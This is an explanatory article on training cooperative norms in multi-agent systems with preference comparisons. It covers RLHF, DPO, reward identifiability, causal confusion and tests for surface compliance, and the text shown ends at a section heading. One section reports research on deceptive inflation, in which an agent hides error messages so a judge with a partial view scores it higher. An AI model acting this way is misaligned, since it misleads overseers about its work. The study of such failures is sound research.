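# Training cooperative norms in multi-agent systems with preference-based reward learning

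## What does it mean to teach agents a cooperative norm from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write a reward formula that captures good behaviour. Preference-based reward learning instead uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two samples of behaviour. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives any behaviour a numerical score, and the agent trains on those scores. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape the behaviour of large language models.

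A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect one another, such as vehicles at a junction. The agents often do better if they all follow a shared standard, such as taking turns or leaving part of a common stock for the others. A cooperative norm is a shared standard that serves the group and that its members expect one another to follow. It is harder to determine whether comparisons can teach agents such a norm, along with the reason for following it, than whether they can produce agents that look cooperative.

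Preference-based reward learning and research on cooperation among artificial agents have separate histories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training one agent at a time. Work on cooperation among artificial agents began before 2011, but it gained a common agenda when Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, called for research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. They included norms among the informal institutions to be studied.

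### Several agents in one world

Researchers usually describe a multi-agent system as a Markov game. Suppose two automated boats fish the same lake. The game has a set of states (where the boats are, how many fish remain) and a set of actions for each boat. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once both boats have acted, and each boat has its own reward function, here the size of its catch. A policy is a boat's rule for choosing actions. Agent $j$ tries to maximise its expected return,

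$$J^j = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of everybody's actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward belongs to agent $j$ alone, while the actions that determine it belong to everyone. This is where the trouble starts, and it gets worse during training, because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the other agents learn.

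*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and the name to Littman in 1994. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same definition for agents built from language models.

If a two-player game has a single state, ends after one step and offers each player only the actions "cooperate" and "defect", it becomes what *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls a matrix game. The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example. A common choice of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

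| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. Against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. So defection pays more whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. (Repetition alters the calculation, since a player can answer today's defection tomorrow.)

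The four payoffs have standard names: temptation ($T = 5$), reward for mutual cooperation ($R = 3$), punishment for mutual defection ($P = 1$) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector ($S = 0$). *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses them to define a social dilemma. Players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection ($R > P$) and to cooperating alone ($R > S$). They must also do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$, here $6 > 5$). Finally, they must have at least one motive to defect, which can be greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The prisoner's dilemma has both.

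Real dilemmas rarely come down to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. An agent steering a boat on the lake has to learn a long pattern of steering and fishing that leaves enough fish behind, and it can cooperate to varying degrees. Researchers therefore also study sequential social dilemmas. They take a Markov game, label some policies cooperative and others defecting, run them against each other many times, and check whether the average long-run returns satisfy the inequalities above.

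### Shared rewards and separate rewards

Many experiments on cooperation involve no social dilemma because they use team tasks, in which every agent receives the same reward and none can gain at another's expense. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Players who care only about winning are in a team task, so each will pass whenever that makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal he scores, their motives become mixed, because a player may now shoot when he ought to pass. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, individual gain conflicts outright with the team's aim, and the players face a social dilemma.

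Credit assignment is difficult in team tasks because the whole group receives a single reward. An agent cannot tell from that reward alone whether its own action helped or a teammate did the work, so some agents may learn to do very little. Separate rewards are easier to learn from, but in a social dilemma they lead agents towards bad equilibria. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma increases an agent's own reward, whereas failing teammates in a team task reduces it.

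For this reason, success in a team task is weak evidence of whether agents will resist temptation. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to concentrate on common interests, and argued that it should be complemented by work on mixed-motive settings, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

### What counts as a norm

A behaviour can be common in a group without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a shared habit that nearly everyone follows for reasons that don't depend on whether the neighbours do it. A norm can also explain conduct when hardly anybody performs the act it prescribes. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a catch. The norm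 of sharing still shaped what they did, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would have missed it.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule people follow on condition that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation) and may sanction those who don't, through penalties or disapproval. Without these expectations, people stop complying. For example, if a large band of thieves settles in an honest town, the townspeople soon lose their reason to be honest.

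On this account, a norm changes the game people are playing. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player ranks exploiting a cooperator first and mutual cooperation second. Where a norm of cooperation exists and the player has the right expectations, mutual cooperation moves to first place, and defecting against a cooperator drops to third, below mutual defection. The new game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach. The philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose 2013 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, instead take accountability to be the distinguishing feature of norms. On their view, a norm entitles members of a group to praise and blame one another.

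A norm also differs from a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Once a convention is in place, following it is in each individual's own interest, whereas a cooperative norm usually requires individuals to do something they would rather avoid. Agents mostly need conventions in team tasks and norms in social dilemmas.

For training, it also matters how social norms differ from legal rules and social preferences. The state imposes a legal rule on a group from outside and spells out both the rule and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms, as *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes them, grow out of repeated dealings and rest on informal sanctions such as gossip or exclusion. A social preference, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, is a stable disposition towards a principle fixed in advance. Someone with that preference may share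 equally in any company, whereas someone who follows a norm of keeping the common bathroom clean does so if the flatmates do.

By these definitions, a reward model that scores cooperation highly seems closer to a social preference than a norm. The designers choose the judges, the judges' choices determine the scores, and each agent learns to maximize its score. The result is closer to a norm if an action's score depends on how the other agents behave and what they expect, or if the agents themselves impose the sanctions. It is debatable whether a trained program has expectations in Bicchieri's sense, but researchers can test whether its behaviour changes with evidence about what others do and approve of.

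### From a comparison to a score

Comparing two samples of behaviour is easier for people than writing a reward by hand or demonstrating the right behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples of handwritten rewards failing, such as when agents quit a game early to avoid losing points. Some behaviour is too hard to demonstrate, and what people do themselves is often not what they would want from a machine.

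Christiano and colleagues built their procedure from three processes that run side by side:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are records of observations and actions.
2. A person watches two short clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit the answers so far, and the policy trains on the new estimate.

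The third step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(A)$ for the total reward that the network gives to clip $A$. Then the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

In the lake example, suppose clip $A$ shows both boats staying out of the bay where the fish spawn, while clip $B$ shows one boat entering the bay and catching all the fish there. If the network scores $A$ at 4 and $B$ at 2, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, about 0.88. Scores of 104 and 102 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

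Training the network reduces the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the person picks $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13. If the person picks $B$, it is about 2.13, and training shifts the network's scores much further. After training on thousands of pairs, the network can score clips nobody has judged. People sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random. That would lower the 0.88 to about 0.84.

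The procedure required little human feedback. In simulated robotics and Atari games, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the agents learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough for behaviours that have no obvious formula, such as doing a backflip or driving with the flow of traffic. Driving with the flow of traffic comes close to a norm of the road, but the other cars in the game were not learning and had no expectations about how the driver should behave.

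### Training language models, with and without a reward model

RLHF for language models usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people choose between them, and a reward model learns from the choices with the loss just described. In the last stage reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$, the model's rule for producing an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so as to maximise

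$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that people judged. On very different answers, the policy can find text that scores well but that no judge would like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token, or fragment of text, to limit this over-optimisation.

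A shortcut came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

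where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the policy and the reference model:

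$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $\beta = 1$ and training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability by $e$ (about 2.7) relative to the reference model and divided the rejected answer's by $e$, the difference inside the brackets is 2 and the predicted preference is again 0.88.

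Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the longer procedure in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Each test involved a single language model, with no other agent that could exploit it or be let down by it. DPO also changes only how training uses the comparisons, not the information they contain.

### What the label leaves out

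Each comparison provides little information. For each pair, Christiano and colleagues stored the two clips and a label for the person's choice. A DPO dataset stores a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and neither format records the reason for the choice.

Several people may all prefer the clip in which both boats spare the spawning bay, but for different reasons. One cares about next year's fish, another wants an equal split of the catch, and a third objects to breaking the boats' agreement to stay out. Their labels are identical, and several different rewards can fit the same comparisons, so the reward model may learn to score clips by any of these criteria or by something none of them had in mind, such as the colour of the water in the bay. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into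 a single number. Short clips can also cut out the events that would justify a choice. When one boat blocks another to punish it for an earlier raid, a two-second clip may show only what looks like an unprovoked attack.

People can also behave the same way for different reasons. Bicchieri notes that a society in which nearly everyone returns favours may contain many different strategies, some punishing ingratitude mildly and others harshly, that all produce the same observable behaviour. People usually follow a norm by default or to avoid sanctions, not with its social benefit in mind. If knowing the benefits of cooperation were reason enough to cooperate, there would be no free riders. Requiring an agent to cooperate for the right reason therefore sets a stricter standard than people ordinarily meet when they follow norms.

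The question still matters in practice because circumstances change after training stops. Suppose the fish begin to spawn in a different bay. An agent that has learnt only to keep out of the old bay will continue to avoid it while overfishing the new one. This is surface compliance, where behaviour matches the norm in familiar cases but fails to serve its purpose when circumstances change. An agent that acts on the reason for the norm will avoid the new bay and be willing to enter the old one, and repainting the boats will not change its behaviour. People comparing clips recorded before the fish moved could not have told the two agents apart.

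## How much can comparisons reveal about why people prefer cooperation?

Two judges may prefer the same clip for different reasons, then disagree about another pair. So what comparisons reveal about people's reasons depends on which pairs they judge, as a small game shows.

### Three rewards that fit the same choices

Suppose judges of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 prefer mutual cooperation to both one-sided defection and mutual defection. At least three reward functions fit these choices: the total of the two players' payoffs, the number of cooperative acts regardless of payoffs, and the total minus the difference between their payoffs.

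| | Mutual cooperation (3, 3) | One-sided defection (5, 0) | Mutual defection (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Cooperative acts** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total minus gap** | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Each function represents a different reason to prefer cooperation: that the group should do well, that cooperating is right in itself, or that the players should do well and equally so. All three give mutual cooperation the top score. If the judges never make mistakes, another thousand judgements of the same two pairs will not rule out any of the three functions.

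Adding a comparison between one-sided defection and mutual defection helps separate the possible reasons. Judges who go by the total (5 against 2) or the count (1 against 0) would choose one-sided defection, while those who go by total minus gap (0 against 2) would choose mutual defection.

The total and the count still rank all three outcomes in the same order, so telling them apart with error-free judges requires a different game, one in which the cooperative act does harm. Suppose each player can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the receiver's by only 1. The total payoff is 0 if nobody gives, −2 if one player gives and −4 if both do. Judges who care about the total will prefer the clip without gifts. Total minus gap also favours not giving, with scores of 0, −6 and −4. Under the count, mutual giving earns the top score of 2, although each player loses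 2. An agent trained on the count would cooperate as intended in the prisoner's dilemma but would also make wasteful gifts here.

### What unlimited data would settle

A reward function is identifiable from a type of data if an unlimited supply of that data would rule out every other function. It is partially identifiable if the data would only narrow the possibilities to a group of functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives these groups for several types of data, including comparisons of trajectories, for a single agent in a finite environment.

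Their results are encouraging at first sight. Suppose judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare clips of every length from every starting point. Their choices then fix the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If the judges compare only complete trajectories from the start, two kinds of freedom remain. The rewards for events that no trajectory reaches can take any value. The reward can also change by potential shaping, which adds

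$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and has the same value in every starting state. In the lake example, this could mean paying a boat for approaching the harbour and charging it for sailing away again. Over a complete trajectory the additions cancel, apart from a constant, and the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues regard ambiguity as harmless when all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use, and potential shaping passes that test.

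Much of the information about why people prefer cooperation comes from the judges' mistakes. Error-free choices would reveal only how judges rank the clips, and doubling every reward would leave that ranking unchanged. Bradley-Terry judges make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so their error rate measures the size of the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the reward is the total, judges will choose mutual cooperation over one-sided defection 73% of the time and over mutual defection 98% of the time. These figures are 73% and 88% for the count, and 99.8% and 98% for total minus gap. Repeating the two original comparisons enough times would therefore distinguish all three rewards.

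That only works if people's mistakes follow the formula. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward multiplied by the judge's attention to that pair, plus a default leaning towards one option. Suppose the observed frequencies are 73% and 98%, or log-odds of 1 and 4. The total fits if attention is 1 for both pairs. The count fits just as well if attention is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Total minus gap fits if attention falls to one sixth when the alternative is one-sided defection. With suitable defaults, every possible reward fits. The paper concludes that a prior, a larger reward model or more labels gathered passively cannot by themselves recover the reward, because the data do not separate its effect from those of attention and defaults.

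The choice of formula also matters because judges might assess a clip by the reward it contains or by how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that earlier work found the shortfall model better for identifying rewards.

Even ideal judges provide information only about what they compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that both the Bradley-Terry model and DPO identify reward differences only within the range the comparisons cover. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are meaningful only between items connected by similar comparisons. If people compare fishing clips only with other fishing clips, and driving clips only with other driving clips, the fitted scores can't reliably rank a sustainable catch against a courteous merge.

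The wasteful gift falls into such a gap when all the training comparisons come from the prisoner's dilemma. Skalse and colleagues observe that if an agent moves to an environment with very different reachable states, its learned reward there depends mostly on the learning program's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that lead it to one function rather than another when both fit the data.

### Why it matters more with two agents

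In the original prisoner's dilemma, a single planner controlling both players would choose mutual cooperation under any of the three rewards, so the ambiguity would do no harm. It can do harm when two separate learners each receive the score in the table as their own reward. Under the total or the count, a player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Under total minus gap, a player who expects defection does better to defect, since mutual defection scores 2 and one-sided defection scores 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, as in Bicchieri's account of a game with a norm, and the agents may settle on the worse one.

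Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined what comparisons must cover for a program to find a Nash equilibrium when each player has its own preference label for every pair of trajectories. Earlier work had shown that data covering the optimal policy is enough for a single agent. Zhang and colleagues proved that covering the equilibrium is not enough with several agents, but that also covering every deviation by one player is sufficient. A program cannot determine whether an agreement is stable without information about what each player would get by breaking it. For cooperative norms, this means judges must see clips of boats raiding the bay while others stay out, as well as clips of everyone staying out. Such coverage helps find a stable outcome, but it does not reveal why the judges approve of it.

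Inferring rewards from demonstrations has a similar difficulty. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that single-agent identification theory can recover only an average of an agent's reward over what the other agent might do. Suppose the other player in the table cooperates half the time. Under the total, cooperating is worth 5.5 on average and defecting 3.5. Under total minus gap, the averages are 3 and 1. Cooperating is better by 2 in both cases, but only total minus gap makes it better to defect against a defector. The average therefore doesn't show how a player should respond to what the other does, which is central to a norm that people follow only if others do.

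### Features that accompany the preferred behaviour

The theory so far assumes unlimited data. With finite data, a reward model can learn to reward a feature that usually accompanies good behaviour but isn't what makes it good, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for it in simulations of a single robot. They used a known true reward to label pairs of trajectories and trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

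| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching a target** | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| **Feeding a patient** | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| **Scratching an itch** | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In all three tasks,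 the learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the failures came from the reward and not from the policy search.

High accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs resembled the training data. Policy training then pushed the robot into states that the comparisons had barely covered. A reward model for the lake could fail in the same way. If boats that spare the spawning bay also tend to sail slowly, the model may reward slow sailing, and agents trained on it may end up hardly moving.

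Tien and colleagues also tested possible remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the true reward also used the misleading input. Larger reward models did not reliably do better. In the scratching task, success depended on a combination of contact, movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model received all the necessary measurements but failed to learn the combination. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. "Keeping an agreement" is probably at least as hard to learn from raw positions and speeds, since it depends on what the boats agreed and who broke the agreement first.

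Leaving out an input that matters can be just as damaging. The feeding policy succeeded 4% of the time when its reward model had no information about the food, compared with 97% when the reward model had that information. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it.

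An agent can misgeneralise even when its reward is correct, learning to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

### Judges who see only part of the interaction

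People judging several agents will often miss private messages, events off screen or the long-term condition of a shared resource. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest and chooses the clip with the higher expected reward. Standard RLHF does not account for the judge's limited view and learns to reward whatever looks good to the judge.

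Suppose a judge on the lake values a season without raids at 10 and a season with a night raid at 0, but sees the boats only in daylight. After an ordinary-looking day, the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody raided at night, and so values the season at 9. That is 9 too high if there was a raid and 1 too low if there was none. If the raid also leaves a visibly larger catch on deck, which the judge likes, training will favour raiding. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that gets a better score by making the judge overestimate it more. In the opposite fault, overjustification, a policy gives up real value to keep the judge from underestimating it, as a boat would if it returned to harbour every hour to show its empty nets. They proved that when observations are deterministic and RLHF settles on a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly optimal,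 that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have chosen. The same problem affects DPO.

An obvious fix is to model what the judge can see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge and a software agent that installs two packages and can hide error messages. Accounting for the judge's partial view produced the optimal policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors. After a successful installation, the judge saw the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices revealed only an average value for the two possibilities.

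This limit remains even with infinite data and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs. Two rewards produce identical choices if their expected values are the same, up to a constant, under every belief the judge might form. Better modelling corrects misinterpretations of the choices, but recovering a distinction the judge never saw requires more information, such as comparisons from some judges who have a full view.

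### Reasons that go unrecorded

Sometimes the information missing from a comparison is about the judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, including who the judge is, which instructions they had, and which of several aims they had in mind.

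In the prisoner's dilemma, 60% of the judges might care about the total payoff and 40% about the total minus the gap between the players' payoffs. All of them would prefer mutual cooperation, but they would split 60 to 40 in favor of one-sided defection over mutual defection. A group of identical judges who were almost indifferent between those two outcomes would produce the same split. In both cases, a standard reward model scores one-sided defection slightly above mutual defection, which misrepresents both kinds of judge in the mixed group. Recording who made each choice would distinguish the two groups, unless each judge's reasons change from day to day.

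Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no number of comparisons lets a method always recover even the ordering of options by their average value across hidden contexts. Standard training in effect combines the judgements using the Borda count, a voting rule. They proposed reward models that give each option a range of possible scores, so that a wide range is a sign of a missing consideration.

The researchers tested the idea on language-model data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict. A cautious version of the method, which scores each answer near the bottom of its range, also helped with prompts written to trick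 a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the best cautious version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them. A wide range of scores also doesn't identify the missing consideration, so someone still has to read the examples and work out why the judges disagreed.

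Comparisons do not fully determine the ranges either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if a model gives each answer an average score and a spread, multiplying every average and spread by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes also collecting labels that rate single answers against two fixed thresholds. With these anchors, a model can recover both the averages and the spreads.

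### Asking better questions

Researchers can reduce much of the ambiguity above by asking better questions. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining types of data with different ambiguities always narrows the set of possible rewards. They also found that most types have similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. The wasteful gift provides a second environment to use alongside the prisoner's dilemma.

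Active learning automates the choice of questions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Many questions yield much less. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a common method of picking the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward. Suppose the three rewards are equally likely and the judges make no mistakes. Comparing mutual cooperation with one-sided defection gives 0 bits, because all three rewards predict the same answer. Comparing one-sided defection with mutual defection gives about 0.92 bits. If the judges choose one-sided defection, only the total and the count remain, and the gift game provides the one bit needed to decide between them.

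Some differences between rewards would never change what an agent does, so they are not worth asking about. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) therefore argues against always choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. It chooses them using measures of how much two rewards differ in ways that matter.

Another option is to ask people for the reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways of driving a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible for their preference. The program chose each question to narrow down how much weight the person gave to each of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulations it learned the true weights faster than with comparisons alone, and in a laboratory study people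 preferred the resulting driving. People also seemed to compare more accurately when they had to name a feature. However, Basu and colleagues note that the program had chosen pairs that differed in few respects, which may have made comparing easier.

All these methods choose among explanations that someone has supplied. If keeping a promise is not one of the seven features, no answer can identify it as the reason for a preference, and a program limited to explanations based on the total and the count will never search for a question about equality. Collecting new comparisons during training does not necessarily help either. Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving the latest policy's behaviour in 50 rounds of further training, and the learned reward still led to poor performance. They sampled trajectories from the policy without selecting ones that would distinguish between rival explanations,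 so better-targeted questions might still help.

### What a pretrained model assumes

Reward models for language usually start as language models already trained on large amounts of text, so they don't need to learn ideas such as waste, fairness or promising from positions and speeds. When the comparisons are consistent with several reasons for a preference, this background may favour the one people intended. A model trained on ordinary talk about gifts might give the wasteful exchange a low score even if no comparison covered it.

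Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that pretraining shapes the learned reward, but in different directions for different models. They examined ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, the open language models from Meta and Google, and compared how these scored possible answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was moderate, and words about relationships were common among the top answers for both. The difference appeared even with identical preference data and training, and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. They traced it to the underlying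 language models.

The same reward models also differed in how they scored moral words that bear on cooperation. With positive prompts, those based on Llama ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about care and loyalty higher. Fairness and care are both reasons to leave fish for another boat, but they can lead to different choices when one boat has a larger crew to feed. These scores were for single words, and nobody tested whether the differences carry over to agents playing a game. Still, they show that developers cannot assume a pretrained model will learn the reason they intended. Developers also can't tell which reason it learned from its accuracy on the original comparisons, since every candidate reason fits them.

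## How can acting on the reason be told apart from surface compliance?

To separate the candidate reasons, testers need new cases: some that change what the norm's purpose requires, and others that change only irrelevant details.

Researchers have studied judgements about waiting in line in the same way. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study with 403 participants about cutting in line at a deli, an airport, a bathroom and a classroom. The cases varied how long the person would hold up the line, how badly off waiting would leave them, and whether cutting in went against the line's function. Someone who has already waited and paid, but got a rotten apple, has a better claim to go straight to the counter than someone who has just arrived. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) adds the case of a customer who only needs a new spoon. It proposes that people decide on such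 exceptions by weighing benefits against drawbacks or by asking what everyone would agree to. An agent that had learnt only "go to the back of the line" would make the customer queue for the spoon.

### Five variations on a familiar case

Suppose two boats have learnt to stay out of the bay where the fish spawn, so that there will be fish next year. Five changes to the situation would help show what they have learnt.

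| Change | On the lake | Acting on the reason | Surface compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | The bay becomes overcrowded, and thinning the fish now helps the stock | Fishes there in moderation | Stays out |
| **Names of actions** | "Enter" and "stay out" become "option 1" and "option 2" | Acts as before | May raid the bay |
| **Partner** | The other boat begins to raid | Does whatever still protects the stock | Repeats its usual behaviour |
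| **Sanction** | The patrol that fined raiders stops | Stays out | Raids if only the fines held it back |
| **Game** | The agents now share a well that can run dry | Limits the water it takes | Takes all it can |

One test is to change the payoffs so that the usual cooperative act works against its purpose, as the wasteful gift did. But a selfish boat would also start fishing in a bay overcrowded with fish, so passing this test means little unless the agent also cooperates when doing so lowers its own payoff.

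Renaming an action should not change the agent's choice, as long as the new name carries no information. "Enter the bay" can safely become "option 2", but not "steal from the village", because the agent could learn from that name what others think of the act.

When a new partner breaks the norm, the right response depends on what the norm is for. If the aim is to save the stock and the other boat is about to take every fish, staying out may achieve nothing. If the boats promised the villagers on the shore to leave the bay alone, one boat's raid doesn't release the other from that promise. Testers need to write down the norm's purpose before they see the results, because otherwise they can explain either response as principled.

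*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) points out that sanctions give agents both a motive to comply and evidence that a norm exists. Removing a sanction therefore removes some of that evidence too. When the patrol disappears, an agent controlling a boat might reasonably conclude that the norm has lapsed. The test is fairer if the other boats visibly continue to spare the bay.

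An agent may fail in an unfamiliar game simply because it doesn't understand the game. For example, if an agent empties a well, testers should check whether it can predict how far the water level will fall before they blame its motives.

### New partners and new scenarios

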